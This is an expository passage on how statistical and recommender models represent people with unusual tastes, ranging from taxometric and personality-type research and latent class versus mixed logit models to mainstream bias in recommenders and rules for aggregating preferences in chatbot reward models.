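Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people differ in kind or only in degree. Most of the evidence now favours differences of degree, although the tests could miss small groups. Economists face the same question when they model the tastes of travellers and shoppers. Either sort of model can fit people's choices well and still misdescribe people with unusual tastes.

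### Two explanations of one correlation

Factor analysis is the standard continuous model in psychology. It starts from the fact that people's answers to related questions tend to go together, and explains this by placing everybody on a few hidden dimensions, called factors. With one factor, person u's answer to question j is

x_uj = λ_j f_u + e_uj

Here f_u is the person's position on the factor, the loading λ_j is how strongly the question reflects the factor, and e_uj is the part specific to that answer. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so two questions with loadings of 0.8 each have a correlation of 0.64.

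Item response theory applies the same idea to yes-or-no answers:

P(yes) = σ(a_j (θ_u − b_j))

The person's position is θ_u, and b_j is the position at which someone is equally likely to say yes or no. The number a_j sets how sharply the probability of a yes rises around that point. Suppose a survey asks whether chatbots should refuse all questions about drugs, with b = 1 and a = 1.5. Someone at 0 says yes with probability 0.18, and someone at 2 with probability 0.82. When a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person and a question in place of two responses.

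Latent class analysis fits the group mixture described earlier, with hidden group g making up a share π_g of the population. Within a group, one answer gives no information about another, so

P(all of u's answers) = Σ_g π_g · P(x_u1 | g) · P(x_u2 | g) · …

Suppose half the population says yes to each of two questions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The share who say yes to both is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were unrelated across the population. The correlation between the answers is 0.64, the same as in the factor model, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether people fall into two groups or vary along a continuous trait.

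A fitted latent class model also gives the probability that a person belongs to each group. In the example of 100 people, 70 have a weight of 1 on detail, 20 have a weight of 0 and 10, the dissenters, have a weight of −1. Suppose someone sees 11 pairs of responses that differ by one unit of detail and picks the less detailed response eight times, as we would expect of a dissenter. By Bayes' rule, the probability is 60 per cent that this person is a dissenter, 37 per cent that they are indifferent to detail and 3 per cent that they belong to the majority. These percentages measure uncertainty about the person's group, not a blend of tastes.

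### Looking for categories

Taxometric methods look for hidden categories, or taxa, using finer patterns than a single correlation. Paul Meehl and colleagues developed them, at first to test Meehl's conjecture that a distinct group of people is vulnerable to schizophrenia.

One taxometric procedure, MAXCOV, sorts people by their answers to one question, or a set of questions, and divides them into slices. The researcher then calculates the covariance between two other questions within each slice. In the latent class example, if a share s of a slice belongs to the first group, the covariance is

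s(1 − s) · (0.9 − 0.1)²

It peaks at 0.16 in a slice where the groups are evenly mixed. It falls to 0.06 where one group makes up a tenth of the slice, and to zero where everyone belongs to the same group. A continuous trait usually produces no such peak.

Researchers at first judged the resulting curves by eye, which could mislead them because skewed answers about a continuous trait can also produce a peak. In 2007, Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a method that simulates two datasets resembling the real one, one with categories and one without, and runs the same procedure on all three. The Comparison Curve Fit Index measures which simulated curve is closer to the real one. If the real curve is three times as far from the continuous simulation as from the categorical one, the index is 0.75. Values above 0.55 favour categories, values below 0.45 favour a continuous trait, and researchers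 treat anything in between as ambiguous.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings, each about one variable in one sample, from 183 articles that used this index. Of the findings, 240 favoured dimensions, 53 favoured categories and 24 were ambiguous. The overall estimate of the index was 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The findings did not clearly favour categories in any of the 17 subject areas. Mental disorders (0.42) were not significantly more categorical than normal differences between people (0.36).

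Of 185 findings from articles that didn't use the index, 58 per cent favoured categories, compared with 17 per cent of findings from articles that did. Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the older types are spurious. They report that, after adjusting for subject area, studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to reach a dimensional conclusion. This figure makes sense only as a rough statement about odds. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 53 of the 160 older findings in the comparison were dimensional, and multiplying about a third by 4.88 gives more than one.

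Seven variables were plausible categories because different research groups had replicated the result and most findings agreed: alcohol dependence, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk, paedophilia and biological sex. The support is thin, since most had only one replication, and for paedophilia four findings supported a category while three supported a dimension. The literature on autism is also still small. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026), a review of autism, ADHD and language disorders, describes the use of taxometric methods in this field as limited.

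A small category could also escape detection. The median sample in the taxometric literature had about 965 people, so it would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Haslam and colleagues doubt that this explains their result. Larger samples gave slightly more dimensional results, and for mental disorders the average index was almost the same in clinical samples (0.401) as in community samples (0.410), although these disorders are far more common in clinics. The clinical comparison doesn't extend to values, because no clinic gathers people who share a rare moral outlook. To include enough of them, a survey would have to recruit them deliberately or be very large.

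### Four dense regions of personality

In 2018, Martin Gerlach and colleagues reported at least four personality types in four questionnaire datasets covering more than 1.5 million people. The questionnaires measured five factors, the "Big Five" traits of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. News coverage presented the result as a breakthrough.

The researchers scored each person on five traits, making each person a point in five-dimensional space. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the spread of points as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds. In the first dataset, with nearly 150,000 people, the best fit had 13 clouds. Clustering methods often produce spurious groups, so the researchers compared the density at the centre of each cloud with the density expected if the five scores were independent of each other. Only four of the 13 centres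 were significantly denser than expected under independence.

Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, list where the four centres lie, in standard deviations from the population average.

| Type | Position of the centre |
|---|---|
| Average | within 0.60 of the average on every trait |
| Role model | neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52 |
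| Reserved | openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centred | extraversion +0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

None of these types is extreme. The "average" type is close to the population's centroid. The others are regions where people are more common than expected, and every centre is within one standard deviation of the average on every trait. Even if the role model's openness were a full standard deviation above average, its centre would be only 1.7 standard deviations from the population's centre in the five-dimensional space. The root-mean-square distance for people is √5, or about 2.2, so many people are further from the population's centre than the type meant to describe them. Archetypal analysis would have put its types at the edge of the same data, as it did with the software engineers.

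Accounts of the study differ on how well the types replicated. Scientific American's *Big Data Gives the “Big 5” Personality Traits a Makeover* reported that the same four types appeared in all the datasets, but according to Ones and Wiernik, two of them appeared in only three datasets. The magazine also reported that most people fell into the average type, but when Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets, they could place only 42 per cent of respondents in any of the four types.

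William Revelle, the only psychologist on Gerlach's team, made the more modest claim in the magazine that people are "fairly continuously distributed throughout the space", with some parts denser than others. He compared the types to large cities. New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Houston have more residents than other American cities, but most Americans live in none of them.

Other large studies have found different numbers of types. *Personality types revisited* lists several that support five clusters and others that support three. One team found three in a German sample and four in an Australian one. According to the review, two of the four profiles from 2018 had not appeared in earlier work. If the types were natural divisions between people, we would expect studies to agree more closely on how many there are.

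### Clusters from skewed data

A Gaussian mixture can fit almost any smooth distribution if it has enough bell curves. A single bell curve is symmetrical, so it can't match a distribution with one peak and a long tail on one side. Adding a second curve in the tail improves the fit even if the data contain only one population. Similarly, in models of how people change over time, a model with several groups can fit skewed data best even when the data come from a single group.

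Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) applied Gerlach's procedure to artificial data of this kind, with two traits, one peak and no clusters. Their commentary has the same title as the original study, *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*. The best mixture had seven clouds, and three of them passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". Only 45.5 per cent of the artificial people belonged to one of the three, which is similar to Freudenstein's 42 per cent.

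Skew accounts for the extra clouds, but they pass the density test only if the traits are also related. For example, suppose two traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. The density at one standard deviation above average on both is then 32 per cent higher than if the traits were independent, although there is no cluster or local peak there. Katahira and colleagues found that the real scores were skewed and somewhat related, but they didn't measure how much this affected the four types.

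In *Reply to Katahira et al.*, Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) responded to an earlier preprint of the commentary and accepted that skew can produce false clusters. When they generated data from the seven-cloud mixture and compared them with the skewed data, they could barely tell the two apart with 145,388 artificial people.

They deny that skew alone explains their result. They divided the personality space into 32 regions according to whether each of the five scores was above or below average, then compared the number of people in each region with the number predicted by a model that had the same skewed scores but treated the traits as independent. The average type straddles several regions, but each of the other three types falls clearly in one. Those three regions were among the five most crowded, and each held many more people than the model predicted.

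This comparison rules out skew alone, but Katahira and colleagues' explanation requires both skew and a relationship between traits. A stronger test would simulate skewed, related traits with a single peak and count how many people fell in the same regions. Gerlach and colleagues also say that they never meant to assign every person to a type, and that they see the types as structure within the traits rather than a replacement for them. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), they share Freudenstein and colleagues' concern about using the types prematurely in personality assessment. The two sides therefore agree on most of the practical consequences.

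### Groups as a rough histogram

Some researchers sort people into groups without believing that the groups exist. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) examines a popular method that groups people by how their behaviour changes over time. The method's developers describe the groups as an approximation to a continuous distribution, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Researchers who apply the method often interpret the groups as real subpopulations.

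The alternative is the mixed-effects model, which represents people as continuous deviations from a shared centre. Sterba and colleagues show that it has nearly the same mathematical form as the group model. The mixed-effects model gives the probability of a person's data by averaging over all possible deviations, while the group model averages over a short list of them. Researchers normally assume that the deviations follow a bell curve in the mixed-effects model, but leave the shape open in the group model.

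A short list of types describes a population only coarsely. If we cut a bell curve in the middle and replace everyone in each half with that half's average, the two averages are 0.80 standard deviations either side of the centre. This keeps only 64 per cent of the variance, and everyone further out than 0.80 looks more moderate than they are.

Using more groups improves the approximation, though in earlier simulations a few groups were enough to recover the average and spread of a continuous distribution to within about 11 per cent. But those simulations varied people along only one or two dimensions and used samples of at least 500. Each further dimension multiplies the number of groups required. If five points approximate one dimension well, a full grid takes 25 points for two dimensions and 125 for three. Sterba and colleagues found that the approximation can get worse with more dimensions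 or smaller samples. When the true distribution departed moderately from a bell curve, which model did better depended on whether the distribution was skewed or had two peaks, and on whether the researchers measured behaviour on a scale or as yes or no.

### How economists model tastes

Economists who study choices among products or routes often start from multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Mixed logit adds differences between people by drawing their weights from a continuous distribution H. The chance that a randomly chosen person picks option A over option B is then

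P(A over B) = average of σ(w · Δ) over all w drawn from H

The analyst has to choose the shape of H, and some shapes imply odd preferences. If people's weights on price follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model implies that about 2 per cent of people prefer to pay more for the same thing. The analyst can prevent this by choosing a distribution that allows only negative weights. Restricting weights to one sign would be a mistake for the level of detail in a chatbot's answers, because it would rule out the ten dissenters in advance.

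Greene and Hensher (2002) contrasted mixed logit with a group mixture in *A latent class model for discrete choice analysis*. Latent class logit replaces H with G groups:

P(A over B) = π_1 σ(w_1 · Δ) + … + π_G σ(w_G · Δ)

The main attraction of a latent class model is that the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, but must instead assume a number of groups. Greene (2014) explains in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that we can interpret the groups as either a real division of the population or an approximation to a continuous distribution. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* describes a later extension that lets tastes vary continuously within each group.

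The example of 100 people shows that a model can fit well and still reveal little about a minority. Suppose everyone compares four pairs of responses, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of detail. We can calculate how many people, on average, would choose the less detailed response zero, one, two, three or four times, and fit both kinds of model to those counts.

| Less detailed choices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
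|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population of three groups | 21.3 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Latent class logit with two groups | 21.3 | 35.1 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Mixed logit with a bell curve | 21.9 | 33.2 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 3.9 |

The two-group model fits almost perfectly, and the bell curve is never off by more than two people. In a real sample of 100, chance alone would typically move the largest count by about five. The bell curve's expected log-likelihood for the whole sample is only about 0.15 below that of the true model. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters would usually prefer the bell curve, which has two parameters, to the two-group model, which has three. The analyst also could not estimate the true three-group model, which has five parameters, because the five counts must add up to the sample size and so supply only four independent numbers.

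The models nevertheless describe the dissenters very differently. The next table also shows how each would describe a dissenter who picked the less detailed response in eight of 11 further pairs.

| Model | People who want less detail | Dissenter's estimated weight after 11 choices | After unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| True three groups | 10%, all at −1 | −0.57 | −1 |
| Two groups | 21%, all at −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
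| Bell curve | 19%, but only 1% at −1 or beyond | −0.28 | −1 |

The two-group model makes the minority look twice as large as it is and its preference about a third weaker. It gives a good early estimate for the dissenter, but more data can never move that estimate beyond −0.64. The bell curve smooths the dissenters into a tail of people with mostly mild preferences. Its estimate for this person moves more slowly but reaches the right answer with enough choices. A developer with few choices per person might therefore prefer groups, while one who expects many has more reason to prefer a continuous model.

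Estimating how many people hold a minority view is harder with either model. Both estimate that about a fifth of people want less detail, when the true share is a tenth, and an analyst might mistake their agreement for evidence that the estimate is right. Collecting more answers from each person would help more than adding people who each answer four questions.

### From personality to values

Types can be a useful summary even if people don't naturally fall into them. A panel that has to discuss a chatbot's behaviour may find four described types easier to work with than five scores per person. Ones and Wiernik, who write for psychologists working in organisations, argue against using types for decisions about individuals, because a type discards information in the separate scores. Two people of the same type can differ greatly on every trait. A developer can accommodate both points by presenting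 types to the panel but using each person's own weights for predictions.

The evidence against personality types doesn't settle whether people's values form types. Personality traits describe how people usually behave and feel, and knowing how extraverted someone is does little to predict what they think a chatbot should say about abortion. Political parties and religions could also produce clusters of opinion by teaching people to hold certain views together, and there is no obvious equivalent for extraversion.

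The closest evidence in the meta-analysis comes from a small group of "other individual differences", which includes religious fundamentalism, racist attitudes and interest in science. The findings for the group as a whole clearly favoured dimensions, but most of those on religious fundamentalism supported a category. Haslam and colleagues left religious fundamentalism off their list of plausible categories because all the replications came from a single article, which studied young people in Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

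They also noticed that their candidates mostly involve specific behaviours, preferences or beliefs, and speculated that distinct paths of learning could create such categories. If so, types may be more likely among values than among personality traits. Researchers could test this by applying taxometric methods, with simulated comparison data, to answers to repeated questions about values. They would need to recruit enough people from each suspected minority to detect a small category.

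## Recommender systems and people with unusual tastes

Film and music services had to deal with differences in taste long before chatbot developers did, and they often have hundreds of ratings from each person. A standard recommender model describes people as deviations from a typical person. Researchers have also measured which users recommender systems serve badly, but studies of reward models have rarely done this.

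### A rating in four parts

A recommender system predicts what a person will like from that person's past behaviour and everyone else's. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the kind of model behind most of their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It predicts person u's rating of film i as

μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

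Here μ is the average of all ratings, and b_i and b_u are how far ratings of film i and ratings by person u tend to be above or below that average. In the last term, q_i lists how strongly the film has each of K hidden factors, and p_u lists how much the person likes each factor. Both lists can contain negative numbers.

In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less. The first three terms add up to 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Now suppose there are two factors, romance and spectacle. *Titanic* scores 0.9 on romance and 0.4 on spectacle. Joe dislikes romance but enjoys some spectacle, so his weights are −1 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, so the full prediction is 3.9 − 0.7 = 3.2 stars.

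The first three terms describe a typical person, adjusted only for Joe's strictness. Because b_u adds the same amount to Joe's predicted rating for every film, it can't change the order of his list, and without the product everybody would get the same ranking. Suppose a second film tends to get 0.1 stars more than average and is at (−0.5, 0.6). With only the first three terms, its predicted rating is 0.4 stars below that of *Titanic* for every viewer. For Joe, the product adds 0.8, which raises his predicted rating to 4.3 and puts the film well ahead of *Titanic*.

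We can move any taste that users share from the product into the b_i terms. If p̄ is the average of everyone's weights, we can subtract p̄ from each p_u and add q_i · p̄ to each b_i without changing any prediction. The product then contains only people's differences from the average person, as in the offset models.

Koren and colleagues fit the model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the factors and of b_i and b_u. The penalty shrinks the estimates for people with few ratings toward the typical person.

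### Who gets the worst recommendations

Researchers sometimes call people with unusual tastes "grey sheep", and they call the tendency of recommender systems to serve these people worse "mainstream bias". They define the group in different ways.

*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) divided users in each dataset into three groups of 1,000 according to how much they favored popular items. The table shows the average rating error of non-negative matrix factorization, a factor model that allows no negative numbers.

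| Dataset and rating scale | Least popular tastes | Middle group | Most popular tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm music, 1–1,000 | 42.5 | 34.0 | 41.1 |
| MovieLens films, 1–5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| MyAnimeList, 1–10 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The recommender systems' error was always largest for people with the least popular tastes, but the differences were mostly small. On Last.fm, the error was almost as large for people with the most popular tastes.

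The recommended items differed more. For MovieLens users with the least popular tastes, recommended films were on average 57 per cent more popular than the films in their histories, compared with 22 per cent for those with the most popular tastes. On MyAnimeList, the figures were 87 and 13 per cent. A system that gave everybody the same list would produce this pattern, because the increase in popularity would be larger for people whose histories contain more obscure items.

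A person can also be unusual by liking a rare combination of famous films. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, therefore measured how much each person's history overlaps with everyone else's. The overlap between two people is the number of items both chose divided by the number at least one chose. Two people with ten films each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. They averaged these scores for each person and divided users into fifths by their averages.

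The next table shows how well an ordinary recommender served the two outer fifths. The measure, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the person chose appear near the top of a list of 20.

| Dataset | Least mainstream fifth | Most mainstream fifth |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.235 | 0.455 |
| Yelp businesses | 0.069 | 0.136 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.110 | 0.160 |

Film and business recommendations scored about half as well for the least mainstream users as for the most mainstream. Some of this gap may come from less data rather than unusual taste, because a user with a short history can't overlap much with users who have long ones.

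Kalra and Daniil (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, similarly found that book readers with niche interests received less personalised recommendations. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites further evidence that recommender systems serve users unequally depending on their language, gender and age.

### How a shared fit loses a small group

Like principal component analysis, a recommender with few factors fits best when it uses them for variation that many people share. Imagine the 100 people as film viewers. Seventy like films A and B, 20 like C and D, and ten like E and F. If we record a 1 for each film a person likes and a 0 otherwise, one factor is enough to reproduce each group's preferences exactly. A factor's singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here it is the square root of the number of people times the number of films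 they like:

- 70 people: √(70 × 2) = 11.8
- 20 people: √(20 × 2) = 6.3
- 10 people: √(10 × 2) = 4.5

With only two factors, the best fit reproduces the ratings of the two larger groups and predicts 0 on every film for the remaining ten people. It still accounts for 90 per cent of the table, measured by squared error.

A penalty can have the same effect even when the model has enough factors for everyone. If it applies once to each person's factors and once to each film's, it lowers every singular value by the penalty strength λ, or to zero if the value is smaller than λ. With λ = 5, the fit keeps 58 per cent of the strength of the majority's preferences, 21 per cent for the group of 20 and none for the group of ten.

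*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) proves a general version for a majority and a minority who like entirely different items. If a system drops all factors with singular values below a cut-off that lies between the two groups' values, it learns all of the majority's preferences and none of the minority's. The paper's model breaks ties in favour of popular items, so the ten viewers would get film A or B.

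In real data, a model can need many more components to fit less popular items than popular ones. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, applied principal component analysis to Last.fm data on 1,867 listeners and 1,529 artists. Halving the error took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. Koren and colleagues suggest 20 to 100 factors for a typical model. That would leave out much of what listeners to obscure artists have in common. Adding factors also allows more varied lists. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove that the number of factors limits how many different rankings such a model can produce.

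A group's activity matters as well as its size. If each of the ten viewers liked five films rather than two, their singular value would be √50, or about 7.1, and a two-factor fit would drop the group of 20 instead. This may partly explain a result in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls users "niche" if the average popularity of their items is below the median, so half of all users are niche. About a quarter of users were both niche and more active than the median, and they supplied roughly 40 per cent of the recorded interactions.

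The researchers trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, then added users of one kind and measured how results changed for the original fifth. Across data on location check-ins, businesses and books, adding active niche users improved overall results more than adding any other kind. It also improved results for niche users by up to 10 per cent. Active mainstream users also added plenty of data but helped less overall, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the benefit.

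Training time can add to the disadvantage. In one example from Pan and colleagues, recommendations for the most mainstream users were best after about 60 passes through the data, while those for the least mainstream users needed nearly 300. A developer who stops when average accuracy peaks may stop too early for people with unusual tastes.

Some users try to correct the system. In a survey of 100 people by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. The researchers prove that members of a majority can sometimes get the system to account for a minority's preferences by engaging with items the minority likes. In a simulation with Goodreads data, this improved recommendations for the targeted readers with little loss of overall accuracy. Majority users who do this are misreporting their own tastes to help the minority.

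### Several interests in one person

Averaging can also misrepresent a single person. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user of Pinterest, a site for saving images called pins, who is interested in painting, shoes and science fiction. Pinterest represents each pin as an embedding of 256 numbers. The average of the embeddings of three pins, one from each interest, was closest to the concept "energy boosting breakfast".

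Suppose, for example, that a user has two unrelated interests at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third topic lies between them at (0.71, 0.71). The average of the two interests, (0.5, 0.5), gives the third topic a score of 0.71 and each interest only 0.5. If we instead score each topic by its closest interest, the two interests get 1 and the third topic gets 0.71.

PinnerSage keeps the interests separate:

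1. Collect the pins that the person saved or clicked in the past 90 days, and start with each pin in its own cluster.
2. Repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, and stop when the remaining clusters are too different.
3. Represent each cluster by its medoid, the member pin with the smallest total squared distance to the others.
4. Score each cluster's importance by counting its pins, giving more weight to recent ones.
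5. Draw up to three medoids, favouring important clusters, and recommend pins similar to them.

A light user might have three to five clusters and a heavy user 75 to 100. An interest with 5 per cent of the total importance would have about a one in seven chance of appearing at least once in three independent draws. If the user's interests were averaged instead, it would hardly change the recommendations. A medoid, like an archetypoid, is a real member of the data, but it comes from the middle of a group instead of the edge.

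Pal and colleagues compared several versions of the system using the later actions of tens of millions of users. Each version recommended up to 400 pins. The table shows how much each version improved on using only the person's latest pin, by two measures. "Similar pins" is the share of pins a person later saved or clicked that closely resembled a recommendation, and "exact pins" is the share that the system had recommended.

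| How the system represents a person | Similar pins | Exact pins |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past pins, favouring recent ones | +28% | +14% |
| One medoid | +33% | +18% |
| Up to three cluster centroids | +105% | +81% |
| Up to three medoids | +110% | +88% |

Most of the gain came from using several clusters; choosing a real pin instead of a centroid added little. In live experiments against the averaging model, saves and clicks rose by 4 per cent on the home page and by 20 per cent for shopping recommendations. These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether people with unusual tastes benefited. There is some reason to think they did, because PinnerSage forms each person's clusters from that person's own actions, so the majority's tastes can't override theirs at that stage.

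Pinterest later returned to one embedding per person. Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues (2022) explain in *PinnerFormer* that 20 or more embeddings per person took up too much storage and slowed the models that rank pins, so those models had usually averaged the clusters anyway. They trained a network to produce a single embedding that predicts a person's actions over the following weeks. This embedding captured longer-term interests better than PinnerSage, so a single embedding doesn't have to be a crude average.

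Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests*, found that a person's dominant interests overwhelmed the single embedding that Pinterest used to represent them when finding candidate pins. One user's results left out food and education, although the user had saved pins about both. The new system for the home page again produces several embeddings per person, some from clusters of past actions and others from topics the person follows. In live tests, it increased engagement and the variety of pins.

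A model with room for several interests won't necessarily learn them. In some of the designs Fan and colleagues tried, only one embedding received a useful training signal, and the others became near copies of it. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (2025) describes this kind of collapse as a general problem for such models.

### Prototypes, experts and archetypes

Non-negative factors did not remove the disadvantage in Kowald's study. For every group, they gave lower errors than a method based on similar users. They also narrowed the gap in error between the outer groups on MovieLens from 0.08 to 0.05 stars, but on MyAnimeList the gap was 0.06 with both methods. The study didn't include a factor model that allowed negative numbers, so it can't show the effect of requiring non-negative ones.

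Pan and colleagues had more success blending whole recommenders. Their system, TALL, trains several "expert" models and takes a weighted average of their predictions for each person. An expert gets more weight if it does well on a separate set of that person's choices. During training, TALL also gives more influence to people for whom its predictions are still improving quickly.

For the least mainstream fifth of users, TALL raised NDCG by 17 per cent on films, 13 per cent on businesses and 27 per cent on CDs. The most mainstream fifth also gained, by 4, 11 and 26 per cent. The absolute gap between the two groups narrowed on films but widened slightly on the other two datasets. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to help the worst-served users, as Pan and colleagues chose to do, or to make service more equal.

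Learned prototypes can gather around the majority. In *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues (2024) studied a recommender that describes users and items by their similarity to prototypes. They found that its prototypes clustered around American items, so they added a penalty that pushes prototypes apart and made the model ignore distant ones. The average rank of rarely chosen items improved by 27 per cent, and that of items from underrepresented countries by 2 per cent. These results concern items, so they are only indirect evidence about users with unusual tastes.

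Archetypes have a clearer advantage for describing users than for recommending things to them. *A Comparison of Methods for Player Clustering via Behavioral Telemetry* (Drachen, Thurau and colleagues, 2014) analysed how quickly 70,014 *World of Warcraft* players advanced through the game's levels. The k-means centroids all looked alike, while the archetypes were varied and easier to label. Principal components and non-negative factors produced profiles of players who lost levels over time, which the game doesn't allow. The researchers did not use the archetypes to make recommendations.

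### Blending imperfect raters

A blend can also be more accurate than any of its parts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each biased toward one company's drugs. If every company has a model, the biases can cancel, leaving a weighted average of the models' aims that matches the doctor's own.

They tested this idea on MovieLens. A language model rated films under 100 differently worded instructions to act as an average viewer, which produced 100 imperfect simulated raters. They then looked for the weighted combination of these raters that came closest to each film's average human rating, choosing the weights on some films and measuring the error on others.

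| Combination of 100 simulated raters | Squared error compared with the best single rater |
|---|---|
| Simple average | higher |
| Non-negative weights that sum to one | about 71% lower |
| Any non-negative weights | about 75% lower |

A simple average reduces errors that differ from rater to rater, but not errors that most of them share. Fitting the weights can give more weight to raters whose errors offset each other. When the weights only had to be non-negative, on average only about 26 of the 100 raters had any influence.

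The experiment tried to match the population's average rating of each film. It therefore shows that a weighted blend of biased raters can recover the typical viewer's ratings, but not whether a blend can match viewers who disagree with that average. Fitting the weights also requires human ratings for many films, so a developer couldn't use this method for a person who hadn't rated any.

A second experiment dealt more directly with individual values. Collina and colleagues used nine language models' answers to American opinion polls to approximate those of individual respondents. Non-negative combinations again beat the best single model, but their advantage over a simple average was less consistent. The results are averages over 50 randomly chosen people per survey, so they could hide large errors for respondents whose views none of the models shared.

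### From films to values

A reward model with too few shared functions can lose a minority's moral views, just as a recommender loses films E and F. Developers could copy the practice of reporting accuracy separately for people with the most unusual preferences, and collect more of their choices. They could also model a person's preferences separately for each subject, since someone may want blunt answers about code and gentle ones about illness.

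Recommender data are less useful for studying opposition. Many systems learn only from positive actions such as saves, clicks and purchases, so an item someone objects to looks the same as one they have never seen. In such data, the ten people in the earlier example who dislike detail would have a weight of 0 instead of −1. People can also prefer obscure films without minding that others watch popular ones, whereas someone who thinks a chatbot should refuse a certain request may object to its helping anybody with it.

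Recommenders can also avoid much of the conflict between their users. A film service can show E and F to ten people without changing what the other 90 see, and it can fill one person's page with films that match several unrelated interests. But a single rule for how a public chatbot answers questions about abortion applies to everyone who uses it. With a richer description of the users, the developer could see who objects to the rule and how consistently, but would still have to decide how much those objections should count.

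## From many represented people to one decision

Even with a perfect model of everyone's preferences, a developer needs a rule for combining them to choose a response. An and Du note that modeling a more varied population changes whose preferences are represented but doesn't determine how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also separates modeling from combining. It takes people's preferences as given and treats average welfare, resistance to manipulation and limits on harm as different goals to pursue over the same set of possible outcomes. The model still limits what the rule can do, because the rule can't give weight to a preference that the model failed to record.

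### Three rules and three winners

The table uses the earlier case in which the ten dissenters in the population of 100 care ten times as much, so their weights are (−10, 0). Its first three rows show each group's scores for the three responses, and its last three show each rule's ratings.

| | A: more detail | B: more warmth | C: less detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in the majority | 1 | 0 | −1 |
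| 20 warmth-lovers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 dissenters | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Borda count | **0.75** | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Average reward | −0.3 | 0.2 | **0.3** |
| Lowest group score | −10 | **0** | −1 |

As before, Borda count picks A and average reward picks C. The third rule, max–min, rates each response by the score of the group that likes it least, so it picks B, which nobody minds. All three rules use the same fully accurate description of the population, so the winners differ only because the rules do.

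Of the three rules, only average reward depends on how strongly the dissenters dislike detail. If their weight on detail is −s, average reward picks A when s is below 5, B when s is between 5 and 9, and C when s is above 9. Borda count picks A and max–min picks B throughout.

A poor description of people's preferences can make the choice of rule irrelevant. Suppose the dissenters are at their original position of (−1, 0), and an offset model has three readings of each person's weights and pulls its estimates toward the mean with λ = 10, as in the earlier example. Even if the readings are exactly right on average, the model places the majority at (0.69, 0.15), the warmth-lovers at (0.46, 0.38) and the dissenters at (0.23, 0.15). All three groups now appear to rank the responses A, B, C, so every rule picks A, and a developer inspecting the ballots would see a unanimous vote. Shrinkage doesn't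 change the average reward here, because the offsets cancel out when everyone has the same amount of data. It does affect the other two rules, because they depend on individual positions.

### Strength of feeling

Blends limit how strong a preference a model can represent. With types at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the strongest dislike of detail any blend can express is −1. The intense dissenters would be represented as mild ones, and choosing by average reward would select A instead of C. A type at (−10, 0) would fix this, but only if the model learned it from the training data. Signed weights have no such limit, although a penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

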